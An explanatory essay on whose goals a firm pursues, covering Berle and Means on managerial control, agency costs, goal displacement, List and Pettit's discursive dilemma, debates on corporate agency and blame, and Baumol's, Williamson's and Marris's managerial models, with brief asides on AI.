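# Whose goals does a firm pursue? Managers, bureaucracy, market selection and the deployment of AI

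## What it means to say that a firm wants something

A firm is an organisation that produces goods or services for sale. Most large firms are corporations, which the law treats as single persons, so a corporation can own buildings, sign contracts and be sued. People also talk as if corporations have desires, saying that a company wants to grow or cares only about profit. Such statements often help customers and competitors guess what the company will do next. It is harder to say what makes them true, because the people in a company want different things.

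Shareholders own the company and elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. The chief executive and a few other executives decide the company's direction, and below them middle managers run departments, draw up budgets and hire staff. Formally, authority runs down from the shareholders, so the company's aims should be theirs.

### Ownership without control

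Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that the owners of large American companies had mostly lost control of them. Means produced the book's statistics (Bratton 2020, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*). The figures on control come from a 1931 article.

In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) replaced the usual division between owners and managers with three roles. Owners have an interest in the enterprise because they gain when it does well, controllers have power over it, and managers carry out its business. One person can fill all three roles, as Henry Ford did at the Ford Motor Company, which he and his family owned outright. But when a child inherits a business, the child has the interest in it, while almost all the power belongs to a guardian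 who gains little from its success. Means held that, for practical purposes, control lies with whoever can actually choose the board or a majority of it.

In a company with hundreds of thousands of small shareholders, the existing management usually controlled the choice of directors. A small shareholder could skip the annual election, cast a vote that counted for almost nothing, or sign a proxy form giving the vote to a committee that management had picked. That committee elected the directors, so the managers could virtually name their own successors. The closest parallel Means found was the Catholic Church, where the Pope picks the cardinals and the cardinals pick the next Pope. At the Pennsylvania Railroad at the end of 1929, the largest shareholder held about a third of one per cent of the stock, and no director or officer held even a tenth of one per cent.

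Means sorted the 200 largest American corporations by who controlled them in 1929. Management controlled 44 per cent of the companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth. People who owned half or more of the stock controlled only 11 per cent of the companies. Means had reasonably reliable information for nearly two-thirds of the companies, and he admitted that many of the percentages rested on "careful guesses". The figures are also too old to describe shareholding today.

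Owners could still win a fight with management if they were rich enough. John D. Rockefeller Jr. held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana when he asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused and denied him the use of the company's proxy machinery. Rockefeller then canvassed the shareholders himself, at considerable expense, and won 59 per cent of all outstanding votes. Somebody with less money or a less famous name might well have lost. Means thought the case probably marked the boundary between control by a minority owner and control by management.

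All of this concerns who has power over a company, not how they use that power. A manager whom shareholders cannot remove may still run the company for profit, out of professional pride or because the bank insists.

Economists now usually discuss the matter in terms of agency. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and gives the agent some power to decide. The principal-agent problem is that the agent has his own interests and information, so delegation has a cost. Shareholders and a chief executive fit this definition, but so do a chief executive and his divisional heads. He cannot monitor them perfectly or for free, and they too can turn some of the company's resources to their own ends.

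### Four answers

Suppose an insurer's shareholders want profit, its chief executive wants it to grow in premiums and industry rank, and its claims managers want more staff. These aims often agree, since a profitable new line of business pleases everyone. They conflict when the insurer could sell policies priced so low that they add to premiums but reduce profit, or buy software that would let the claims department do the same work with fewer people. If the insurer sells those policies, turns down the software and keeps hiring, newspapers might report that the company wants to grow, without saying whose goal that is.

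One answer is that a firm's goals are its owners' goals. On this view the insurer wants profit, and its cheap policies are either a mistake or a bet on later profit. But shareholders' goals differ, since some want dividends next year and others can wait twenty years. Economists have mostly set that difficulty aside. *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, a book chapter on the history of the idea, describes how they came to treat the firm as a distinct entity that maximises its own value, whatever individual shareholders might prefer.

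Another answer is that a firm wants what the people in key positions want, the few whose decisions can redirect it. On this view, the insurer sells the cheap policies because its chief executive likes running a large company and nobody stops him. *Organizational Goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018), a review of the research, reports that scholars have typically linked profit with shareholders and growth with top managers, especially those who own no part of the firm.

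A third possibility is that the goal belongs to the managerial bureaucracy, the salaried hierarchy of managers as a whole. No single claims manager can redirect an insurer, but together the managers write the reports and forecasts behind the budget, and a chief executive who reads nothing else may approve the extra staff without caring about it either way. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia entry by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, covers the older sociology behind this idea. Max Weber described bureaucracy as a hierarchy of offices that runs on written rules and can easily replace its office-holders. Robert Michels, who studied German socialist parties and unions, argued that their leaders came to care more about the strength of the organisation than about its radical programme. Later researchers found an American printers' union that had avoided this because it had an internal two-party system,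 so Michels's "iron law" was at least too strong. His cases were also not firms. The philosophy of group agency addresses whether a body of managers can literally have a goal of its own, beyond the goals that many of them happen to share.

The last answer is that market selection can make a firm act as if it had a goal, even if nobody in it has that goal. Suppose that insurers differ in the size of their claims departments for accidental reasons, and that those with large departments settle claims faster, keep their customers and expand while the others shrink. After twenty years, most of the surviving insurers have large claims departments. An outsider would say that insurers want them, though no one chose them for the advantage they gave. Fama and Jensen (1983) apply this kind of reasoning to the corporation itself and credit the economist Armen Alchian with an early version from 1950.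 They argue that the separation of decision-making from risk-bearing survives partly because specialising in one or the other has benefits. If they are right, the arrangement that troubled Berle and Means may persist because it works tolerably well, including for owners.

The four answers are compatible. Owners can tie a chief executive's pay to profit, the claims department can slant what he reads, and competition can determine which insurers survive. Richard Cyert and James March, whose 1963 book Kotlar and colleagues treat as a founding text, held that only individuals have goals. They saw the firm as a coalition of shareholders, managers, employees and others, whose continual bargaining produces what look like the firm's goals. Jensen and Meckling similarly compare the firm to the wheat market. Hardly anyone credits that market with motives, and they think it equally mistaken to credit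 a firm with them, since its behaviour is also the outcome of many people's conflicting aims. On this view, the cheap policies and the growing claims department might be a compromise that nobody would have chosen as a whole. The shareholders got a passable dividend, the chief executive got his premiums, and the claims managers got their staff. It is then useful to ask how much of the outcome each party accounts for.

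### Stated and operative goals

None of these answers can be checked against what the insurer prints in its annual report, which will say something about serving policyholders.

An organisation's stated goal is the one it announces, and its operative goal is the one its decisions serve. The sociologist Charles Perrow drew this distinction in 1961, calling stated goals "official", and researchers still use it.

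At one real insurer, the operative goal was far from the stated one. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, describes a health-claims division that wanted accurate payments and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the division paid too little and kept quiet when it paid too much. Writing to a doctor for clarification took time, and the company also tracked the share of claims it paid within two days. New employees soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" The operative goal was to pay quickly and without complaints, which matched neither the stated goal nor anything the owners could have wanted. Sociologists call this goal displacement, when a rule or measure that began as a means becomes an end. Kerr tells the story as an illustration and gives no figures for the overpayments.

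It is also hard to infer a firm's goals from its decisions. Perrow, who wrote the part on goals in Blau and colleagues, points out that nearly any end can also count as a means to some further end. When the American polio foundation took up other diseases, one could say that it had changed its goal, or equally that its goal had always been medical research, its own survival or its top executives' prestige, and that only the means had changed. The same problem arises with the insurer, because size can be a means to profit, since a larger company may spread its fixed costs over more policies. So an observer can learn much only from decisions where size and profit conflict, such as those about the cheap policies.

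### The replacement test and the pressure test

Two imagined changes help distinguish the four answers. In the replacement test, we change the people and see whether the firm's goal changes. In the pressure test, we keep the people but change the competition the firm faces, and again see whether the goal changes. For the insurer, the predictions are as follows.

| Whose goal? | New chief executive | New managers throughout, chief executive included | Fiercer competition, same people |
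|---|---|---|---|
| The owners' (profit) | Still profit | Still profit, after some disorder | Still profit, by different methods |
| Key people's (size) | Whatever the successor wants | Whatever the new chief executive wants | Still size, while the money lasts |
| The bureaucracy's (more staff) | Still more staff | Depends on whether posts or habits sustain it | Still more staff, with resistance to cuts |
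| Nobody's (market selection) | No lasting change | No lasting change | Shifts towards whatever now survives |

Whether a bureaucracy's goal persists under new managers depends on what produces it. If a claims manager's salary depends on how many people report to him, his replacement will want more staff too. If the old managers had merely taught one another to keep hiring, replacing them all at once would end that goal, but replacing them one at a time would not, because each newcomer would learn from those who stayed.

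The replacement test is good at identifying the influence of key people. If a new chief executive prefers high margins and the insurer drops its cheap policies, while its owners and market stay the same, the old preference for size was probably his predecessor's. We learn much less if the firm's behavior doesn't change after a replacement, because the owners, the bureaucracy or market selection could explain that equally well, and so could a board that hired someone with the same preferences.

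The replacement test also has to account for whoever does the replacing. If Standard Oil of Indiana had changed course after Stewart left, Rockefeller would have deserved as much of the credit as the new chairman. Perrow's study of a general hospital has a related difficulty, because the people in control and their surroundings changed together. Control passed from the trustees to the doctors and then to the administrators, and the operative goals changed with it. The hospital turned from poor Jewish patients towards middle-class Jews and gentiles, and gave research more weight relative to teaching, while its official statements changed only gradually. But by Perrow's account in Blau and colleagues, control changed hands in response to new technology and new consumer demand, so either the new people or the new conditions could have changed the goals.

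The pressure test is better at finding aims that a firm pursues only when it has spare money. Cyert and March called this surplus organisational slack. It lets a firm pursue several aims at once, and it shrinks in lean years. If rivals force the insurer's prices down and the claims department contracts, slack was probably paying for the extra staff. The test alone cannot show how the change came about. The chief executive may have become worried, or the shareholders may have put pressure on him. Across a whole industry, the insurers that kept hiring may instead have gone bankrupt, leaving the leaner ones behind. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central perspective and debates in organization theory*, list among the standing disputes of their field whether organisations change by adapting from within or because their environment selects among them. To find out which happened among insurers,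 one has to follow many of them and see whether the same companies changed their ways or the unchanged ones disappeared.

If a firm doesn't change under pressure, its goal may already have been profit, or the pressure may have been too weak. The tests are more useful when run together. Suppose a new chief executive makes a large difference at insurers with few competitors and almost none at insurers with many. Then the key people's answer would be right for the first group and the selection answer for the second, and competition would determine how much discretion a chief executive has.

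### Blame, persuasion and authority

Suppose the insurer now starts to delay payment on valid claims. The blame falls largely on the owners if they demanded the delays, or on the chief executive if he thought of them alone. If the delays grew out of departmental targets that no one person designed, there may be no single culprit, but the people who could have changed the targets and did not are still open to criticism. A chief executive who approves the delays because his competitors already do the same has a reason, and perhaps an excuse, but he still bears some blame for approving them.

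Persuasion depends even more directly on the answer. A campaigner might write to an insurer's shareholders or wait for a new chief executive, but neither will do much good if market pressure is what makes the insurer stall on claims. An insurer that pays promptly at higher cost may lose customers to those that stall, so a rule that binds every insurer would do more.

When a supervisor tells a clerk that the company wants certain claims held back, the instruction seems to carry the authority of the whole firm. It may come from the board, or from a department head who wants a backlog to justify more staff. In the second case, the supervisor is invoking the authority of people who never gave the order and might have forbidden it. An AI model given the clerk's job is in the same position, since a particular person or office writes the instructions it receives in the company's name.

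## Philosophical arguments about whether a firm can have goals of its own

Cyert and March, who saw the firm as a coalition, held that only individuals can have goals. Some philosophers disagree. They claim that a company's procedures can turn its people's judgements into a decision that few or none of them would have made alone, and that such a decision belongs to the company. They don't suppose that the company has a mind separate from its staff.

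### Internal decision structures

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French made an early case that a firm can have goals of its own. He argued that a corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions. The rules determine what counts as a decision of the company rather than of somebody who works there. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarises French's conclusion that this structure subordinates and combines what individuals intend and do, so that we can truthfully redescribe their acts as the corporation's own intentional act.

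Suppose the insurer stops selling flood cover. An actuary recommends it because she fears large claims, the finance director signs because he wants the money for an acquisition, and most of the board votes for it because the chairman asked them to. On French's view, it is true both that several people sign and vote for reasons of their own and that the insurer leaves the flood market to protect its solvency. The minutes give solvency as the reason, even though only the actuary acted for that reason.

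Critics objected that the official structure often misdescribes how companies decide. If the chairman settled the matter over dinner and the rest was a formality, the intention was his, whatever reason the minutes give. So French must appeal to the structure that actually operates. That structure must also do more than record what the company's members already think. If the insurer's view on every question were simply the view of most of its managers, "the insurer's view" would only be shorthand for theirs.

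### The discursive dilemma

Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a firm often cannot work like that. Suppose three managers agree to launch a product if and only if it is safe and there is demand for it. They then vote.

| | Is it safe? | Is there demand? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager B | Yes | No | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

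Each manager reasons correctly. But if the firm adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the product is safe, that people will buy it, and that it should not be launched. This happens because only A belongs to both the majority that thinks the product is safe and the majority that thinks people will buy it.

Three judges may have to decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant's conduct broke it. A majority can answer yes to each question even though only one judge answers yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. The outcome then depends on whether the court counts votes on the two questions or on the verdict. Legal scholars had already noticed this problem in courts when List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, called it the discursive dilemma.

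List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company where three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each doubts a different one of these points, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each point still has a two-to-one majority, so if the company decides by those majorities, it makes a sacrifice that all its members oppose.

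Such contradictions cause problems because managers settle related questions months apart and other people rely on their answers. Suppose the three managers vote in January that the product is safe, and the firm tells its regulator so. In March they vote that there is demand, and a bank lends the firm money for a factory. In June a majority opposes the launch, although the firm has already said that both conditions hold. The bank can't plan around a borrower that accepts the reasons for a launch but rejects the launch. List and Pettit give the example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June. When the party considers cuts to other spending in September, it has to fit its answer to the earlier promises or take one of them back.

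So the managers must overrule a majority, either by launching against the wishes of B and C or by reversing the firm's position on safety or demand.

List and Pettit prove that no procedure for combining individual views can guarantee group judgements that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them, if it meets three conditions. The procedure must accept any combination of rational individual views, give everyone's views equal weight and treat every question alike.

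The example of the three managers shows why. "It is safe", "there is demand" and "we should not launch" each have exactly two supporters. A procedure that considers only the number of supporters, and treats every question the same way, must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the firm decides against a launch that its own views require. If it rejects them and must still take a view on each question, the firm holds that the product is unsafe and has no demand, but should be launched.

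Groups therefore have to give something up. They can vote only on the reasons and let the conclusion follow, in which case the product goes on sale, or they can let one person decide. They can also require a larger majority, but with three linked questions it must exceed two thirds to guarantee consistent answers, which among three managers means unanimity. These managers don't all agree on any of the questions, so the firm would reach no view on any of them.

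The dilemma also disappears if the managers can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. With an odd number of managers, majority voting then never produces a contradiction, and the firm's opinions are exactly those of the manager in the middle.

### How much independence this proves

If the firm votes on the reasons and follows them, it launches a product that two of its three managers wanted to shelve. More generally, List and Pettit argue in *Group agency and supervenience* that a rational group's judgement on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgements on that same proposition. They also hold that everything the group does as an agent depends on what its members contribute. Anyone who knows what A, B and C think about safety and demand, and which procedure they use, can work out what the firm will do, but their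 opinions about the launch itself are a poor guide.

In the example of the three managers, the firm has a judgement of its own but not a goal of its own. The managers disagreed about facts, while all three wanted to launch products that were safe and would sell. The employee-owned company comes closer to having its own goal, since it gives up money that all its members wanted to keep. However, its members chose the procedure and could presumably drop it.

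A more independent goal might build up from a firm's past promises. If one board promised growth to lenders and a later one promised jobs to a town, the present managers might have to follow a plan that they dislike and that neither board would have chosen. New managers would inherit the same promises, so the goal could pass the replacement test. But they might instead break or renegotiate them, and the theorem doesn't establish which is more likely.

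Power is also shared much less equally in most firms than in a committee of three. List and Pettit observe that directors in many corporate bodies implicitly have the authority to keep the group consistent, subject to appeal and shareholder revolt. If a chief executive decides alone, the firm's judgements are hers and are as consistent as she is. The idea of a group that acts through an authorised spokesman goes back to Thomas Hobbes. Pettit regards realism about such groups as redundant, because one could say everything that matters by talking about individuals. The argument from voting therefore gives no reason to think that a firm of this kind has goals beyond those of the people in key positions.

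### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

On a less demanding view, a firm has a goal if describing it as having one helps people predict what it will do. List holds a stronger view. According to Fourie, he counts anything as an agent if it represents how things are, has states that encode how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks well-organised firms, courts and states really are agents, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour.

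In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) argues that corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent. Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. An insurer, for example, learns of storms and price cuts through its staff and computers, and it acts by paying claims and changing premiums. Kuipers adds that a corporation keeps some of its knowledge in databases and memos, but most in employees' heads. It draws inferences through its business processes and when colleagues check one person's proposal against the company's priorities.

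A thermostat is also an agent by Russell and Norvig's definition, so meeting that definition does not prove much. Kuipers relies more on the claim that a large corporation's goals and plans are distinct from those of any one person. His main example is Apple's firing of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which he says would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. He makes no such claim for a tiny company, whose agency he cannot distinguish from that of its creators.

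Kuipers accepts that one could also describe Jobs's dismissal as a political fight among Apple's senior managers, but he thinks such fights are how a corporation makes decisions, much as competing signals between neurons determine which neuron fires. The dismissal shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was anything more than the managers and directors who beat him. Kuipers also holds that checks and balances usually keep even a founder or chief executive from changing a corporation's priorities very much. This amounts to a prediction about the replacement test, but he gives no figures for it.

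The predictive view works better for some predictions than for others. A rival that cuts its prices can expect the insurer to respond, even if the rival does not know who sets the insurer's premiums. Someone predicting whether the insurer will sell itself to a competitor would do better to ask about its directors and chief executive, because a new chief executive could reverse years of past conduct. Even good predictions would not show whether the insurer's goal came from the owners, the executives, the bureaucracy or competition.

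### Conscious minds and blame

Manuel Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, whose intentions it carries out and also shapes. Fourie considers this the strongest and most sustained objection to corporate agency. In later work, Velasquez distinguished the intrinsic intentionality of a person, whose beliefs and purposes literally exist in a conscious mind, from the "as-if" intentionality of a group. On his account, we may attribute beliefs and purposes to a group by analogy with a person, or because somebody, often in the legal system, has declared that we are to treat it like one.

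Velasquez would explain the product launch by pointing to three people who voted and agreed to follow a rule. He can accept that two of them disliked the result, since people often follow a procedure and dislike the outcome. His argument is a serious problem for French, whose own argument requires that corporations have intentions in the full sense. It matters little to the predictive view, which requires only an analogy good enough to forecast what the firm will do.

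The dispute matters more when something goes badly wrong. Pettit's *Responsibility incorporated* (2007) begins with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found sloppy checking and management at every level of the ferry company. Yet the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault, and nobody received what might seem an appropriate penalty.

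Pettit argues that it makes sense to blame a company as well as its members. He holds that an agent is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a choice that matters, can judge which options are better and can act on that judgement. In *Responsibility Incorporated* he argues that organised groups routinely meet these conditions, and that members may have excuses that the company lacks. For instance, one sailor might reasonably have assumed that a colleague would make a check, but the company could have made sure that somebody did.

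An individualist can answer that this only moves the blame to the managers who could have introduced better checks. Fining the company also takes money from shareholders who had no part in running the ferry. The philosopher Joel Feinberg used the term vicarious liability for holding a whole group liable for the faults of a few, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains that this conflicts with the ideal of holding people responsible for their own voluntary acts. The law sometimes makes parents liable for what their young children do, but this does not make parent and child a single agent. So a company's legal liability does not prove that it has intentions.

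Kuipers takes a middle position. He credits corporations with goals and plans but thinks it unlikely that they are conscious. He argues that they have no conscience because they cannot feel shame or guilt, and so cannot be responsible in the sense that a person is. If he is right, a firm could have goals without being an appropriate target of blame. In a survey of the field, Fourie treats the legal agency of corporations as conventional and their moral agency as contested. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) addresses a more basic open question, whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with one in which individuals synchronise their intentions.

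### Money for Joe and money for Apple

*The UFAI among us*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts instead from what employees want. UFAI stands for "unfriendly artificial intelligence", an AI whose goals are bad for people. The post suggests that corporations are already artificial intelligences made up of people.

In the post's main example, Joe works for Apple. He wants more money for himself, and he thinks Amnesty International deserves money more than Apple does. If Joe could write his values into Apple, it would give money to him and to Amnesty. Instead it tries to make money for itself, as if it had copied Joe's wish, "more money for me", and the word "me" now referred to Apple. Joe would never have made that change on purpose, so the post concludes that he is not consciously directing the process. A later comment makes the same point about an imaginary ACME Corporation.

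The argument does show that Apple is not simply carrying out its employees' wishes, but few people would have thought it was, since an ordinary employee has no power to redirect the company. Joe wants money for himself, and Apple pays him to help it make money. A wage is enough to explain why selfish employees serve a goal that is not theirs. The remaining question is who decided what they would be paid to do.

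One commenter argues that a firm pursues its owners' goals. On this view, "make money for Apple" is a roundabout way of saying "make money for Apple's shareholders", and employees, like customers, have market power but don't set the company's goals. This works well for a company whose profits reach its shareholders, but less well for one that spends its profits on acquisitions they would have refused. The small shareholders Means described could do little to stop such an acquisition. Kuipers goes further and claims that increasing shareholder value really means increasing the corporation's own assets, and that the corporation is in danger if its shareholders sell in large numbers. But a shareholder who sells to another investor takes no money out of the company, so this danger is smaller than he suggests.

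Another reply is that a firm's goal comes from its founders. They wanted money, so they built a company that would make money and pay them out of it. If they had wanted something else, the company would have had a different goal. This explains well how the goal began, but not why it might continue after the founders have changed their minds.

Kuipers describes one such case, in which the founders of Craigslist, a website for classified advertisements, took steps to protect its culture at the expense of shareholder value. A Delaware court ruled in 2010 that directors who had chosen the for-profit form had to promote the company's value for its stockholders. The founders' original choice bound them only because another shareholder, eBay, objected. The law does not require directors to pursue profit in every decision. Kuipers concludes from other cases that they may consider employees or the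 environment if they can justify doing so by the shareholders' long-term interests.

A comment in the discussion notes that some people cite executive pay against the post's argument. If executives have arranged for the company to enrich them, then Joe's boss has written "money for me" into the firm's behaviour, even though Joe couldn't. High pay alone is weak evidence of this, because owners might willingly pay a fortune to someone who makes them even more. Higher pay at companies whose shareholders are too scattered to object would be stronger evidence. Even then, pay is only one use of a company's money, and the executives' greed would not explain how the rest is spent.

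A participant in the exchange sensibly suggests that if Apple makes a lot of money and none of it goes to the people who supposedly influence Apple, that is evidence that the company's goal is independent of them. Few large companies would pass this test, since some of the money normally reaches shareholders or executives. But failing it would not prove that these people control the company, because they could also benefit from a goal that competition had imposed. The post leans towards competition as the source of the goal, and suggests that anything about as intelligent as a person would come to value resources and power in a competitive environment.

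### Possible agents and actual ones

List and Pettit's theorem makes it hard to deny that a firm can hold a view that most of its people reject. It is enough for its managers to disagree in the right pattern and put consistency above the majority's wishes, and for nobody to overrule the result. With a long enough record of commitments, such a firm might conceivably acquire a goal that none of its people share.

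Arguments of this kind cannot establish how many firms are like that. At the insurer, the product committee may follow its own earlier votes even when its members regret them, or it may wait to hear what the chief executive prefers. To find out, someone would have to sit in on the meetings or see what the committee does after the chief executive leaves the firm.

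## Economic models of managers who pursue their own aims

Economists usually model one manager who wants something for himself, such as a comfortable office or a larger department, and work out what he will do with money that belongs partly to other people. Such models can explain why a firm keeps doing things that its owners would refuse to pay for. They don't assume that anyone but the manager has a goal, and economists have mostly left aside the question of whether a committee can have one.

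### One manager and his perks

Jensen and Meckling worked out the basic case. In their model, a perk is anything the manager enjoys at the firm's expense, such as thick carpets, purchases from his friends or a bigger computer than the work requires. Suppose he owns a share *a* of the firm. A perk that costs 100 makes the firm worth 100 less, but he loses only *a* times 100, because the other shareholders lose the rest. He therefore takes a perk whenever he values it at more than *a* times its cost.

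Suppose a private dining room costs the firm 100 and is worth 30 to the manager. If he owns 10 per cent of the firm, he loses 10 and gains 30, so he builds it, and the other shareholders lose 90. If he had the same tastes but owned the whole firm, he would lose 100 to gain 30, so he wouldn't build it. Even a sole owner doesn't simply maximise profit, since he would pay 100 for a dining room worth 120 to him.

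Each director of the Pennsylvania Railroad held less than a thousandth of its stock, so on this rule alone he would have spent 1,000 dollars of the company's money on anything worth more than a dollar to him. If real managers are more restrained, something besides their shareholdings must be restraining them.

Jensen and Meckling's explanation begins with the sale of the shares. Suppose a founder owns all of a firm worth 1,000 and sells 90 per cent of it. If the buyers trust him, they pay 900. He then builds the dining room, and the firm's value falls to 900. He has 900 in cash, shares worth 90 and a dining room worth 30 to him, or 1,020 in all. But buyers who expect this will pay only 810. He still builds it, and has 810 in cash, shares worth 90 and the same dining room, or 930 in all. He would have had 1,000 if he could have convinced them that he would not build it.

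So the founder has a reason to accept supervision. Shareholders can spend money on monitoring him, through audits, budget limits or pay schemes. He can also spend money on bonding, which means guaranteeing his good behaviour, for instance by accepting a contract that limits his powers. If an audit costs 20 and rules out the dining room, the firm is worth 980, and the founder gets all of that through the share price, whoever pays the auditor. If the auditor misses a small perk that costs the firm 10, that 10 is the residual loss, the harm that remains despite the precautions. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and residual loss, which comes to 30 here.

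The model has one manager, who makes one decision, and outside shareholders who have no vote. It fits a founder better than a manager hired long after the firm was founded, who has no shares to sell and could pay for his perks in advance only by accepting a lower salary. Jensen and Meckling themselves doubted that perks were the main problem. They thought the main problem was more likely to be that a manager with a small stake would stop looking for profitable new ventures, because learning a new technology takes effort.

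Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, point out that even a small percentage stake can be a lot of money. Suppose a chief executive's whole wealth is a 5 per cent stake in a company worth 1 billion dollars. If he spends 100 million on a project that returns nothing, he loses 5 million, a tenth of his wealth, and they find it implausible that he would enjoy the project that much. He would still take a company flight that cost 100,000 dollars if it was worth more to him than his 5,000-dollar share of the cost. The rule therefore gives more reason to expect small perks than large wasteful projects.

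Share ownership is also a poor defence against theft. A manager who steals a dollar from the firm loses only his share of it as an owner, so he comes out ahead unless he owns the entire firm. Ma and Shleifer think this explains why Berle and Means, who worried mainly about self-dealing, relied on the law rather than incentives. To Ma and Shleifer, perks now seem minor, and the main problems where the law protects investors well are low effort and excessive expansion.

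### Sales, staff and growth

In the late 1950s the economist William Baumol proposed that managers of large firms with few competitors care more about sales than about profit. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces how the idea took its final form. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith read a draft and complained that Baumol's businessmen cared about sales when they set prices but about profit when they invested. Baumol admitted that sales and profit could not each matter more than the other, and settled on a compromise in which managers maximize sales revenue while keeping profit above some minimum.

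Suppose a firm that wants to sell *q* units must charge a price of 100 minus *q*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Its profit is then *q* times (80 minus *q*).

| Units sold | Price | Sales revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| 45 | 55 | 2,475 | 1,575 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Profit is highest, at 1,600, when the firm sells 40 units. If the managers want to sell as much as they can but must earn a profit of at least 1,575, they will sell 45. Output is then an eighth higher than the owners would want, but profit is less than 2 per cent lower. The owners would hardly notice the difference, particularly as they do not know that 1,600 was possible. Customers benefit because they pay 55 instead of 60.

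The shortfall is so small because the profit curve is almost flat near its top. Profit in this example equals 1,600 minus the square of the distance from 40 units, so a deviation of one unit lowers profit by 1 and a deviation of five units lowers it by 25. Managers can therefore move a fair way from their owners' preferred output before profit falls much. Even with very patient owners, they have no reason to go beyond 50 units, because past that point the lower price reduces revenue as well as profit.

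Baumol's theory, unlike profit maximisation, predicts that a fixed cost can change a firm's price. Suppose the government charges the firm a licence fee of 16 a year. A profit maximiser pays the fee and goes on selling 40 units at 60, since no other price would earn more. The sales maximiser must still earn 1,575 after paying, so it cuts output to 43 and raises its price to 57. Baumol expected large firms to pass on higher overheads in this way, giving up sales they would rather have kept. With a fee of 25, both firms sell 40 units at the same price. Fiercer competition also reduces profit, so it could similarly make managers behave as their owners wish without changing what the managers want. But shareholders may accept less than 1,575 if profits fall across the whole industry, which would leave the managers some of their freedom.

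It's harder to say why managers would want sales. Baumol argued that their salaries and the range of activities they control depend more on the firm's size than on its profit. He also argued that falling sales drive away customers, retailers and lenders, but an owner who cared only about long-run profit would worry about that too. Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, suggest that a manager might expand a business only to make himself expensive to replace. Suppose a chief executive has a special talent for flood insurance and earns one per cent more on the business than any replacement would. Dismissing him would cost 10 million dollars a year if the business were worth 1 billion, and 20 million if he had doubled it.

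Oliver Williamson added a preference for staff. Williamson (1972) calls this an "expense preference", because managers value certain spending for more than it adds to profit. Suppose a claims clerk costs 40,000 a year and saves the insurer 30,000. An owner would not hire her, but a department head willing to give up 15,000 of the company's profit for another subordinate would. Shareholders limit managers in this model too. As Koutsoyiannis (1975) explains in *O. Williamson's Model of Managerial Discretion*, they and the financial markets require a minimum profit for dividends, and managers who fail to earn it risk losing their jobs. Williamson observed that in some companies with volatile demand, white-collar employment rose and fell more over the business cycle than blue-collar employment, as one would expect if managers hired more office staff in good years than was profitable.

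In *A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (Marris, 1963), managers try to make the firm grow as fast as possible while keeping a minimum level of profit. To grow steadily, a firm must increase the demand for its products and its supply of capital at the same rate. Advertising and new products raise demand but reduce profit, while much of the new capital comes from retained profit. Marris's managers therefore value profit mostly as a source of money for expansion. *Marris's Model of the Managerial Enterprise* (Koutsoyiannis, 1975) describes how the skills of the existing management team and the managers' desire to keep their jobs limit this pursuit of growth. Marris included the danger that an outsider would buy a neglected company and replace its managers, though how well takeovers discipline managers has to be tested with data.

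Jensen later came to think that growth was the greater problem. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), Ma and Shleifer find one idea behind all his work, that people in an organisation have different objectives and that their conflicts are costly. By 1986, they write, he thought that managers of highly profitable firms with few good projects would rather spend the money on expansion than return it to shareholders. He proposed debt as the remedy. For example, a manager with 100 in spare cash may put it into a new division worth 80, because shareholders cannot force him to pay a dividend. If the firm owes 100 to a bank, he has to hand the money over or risk bankruptcy.

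The managers in Baumol's, Williamson's and Marris's models all want to expand the firm in some way, and all must earn some profit to avoid interference. It is therefore hard to tell from a company's expansion whether its managers enjoy running a large firm, want more staff or fear for their jobs.

### The firm as a coalition

*Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) traces Williamson's dissertation to the same research project as Cyert and March's book. But Williamson, like Baumol and Marris, wrote as if a firm's managers all wanted the same things. Cyert and March dropped that assumption and asked how people who disagree can run a company.

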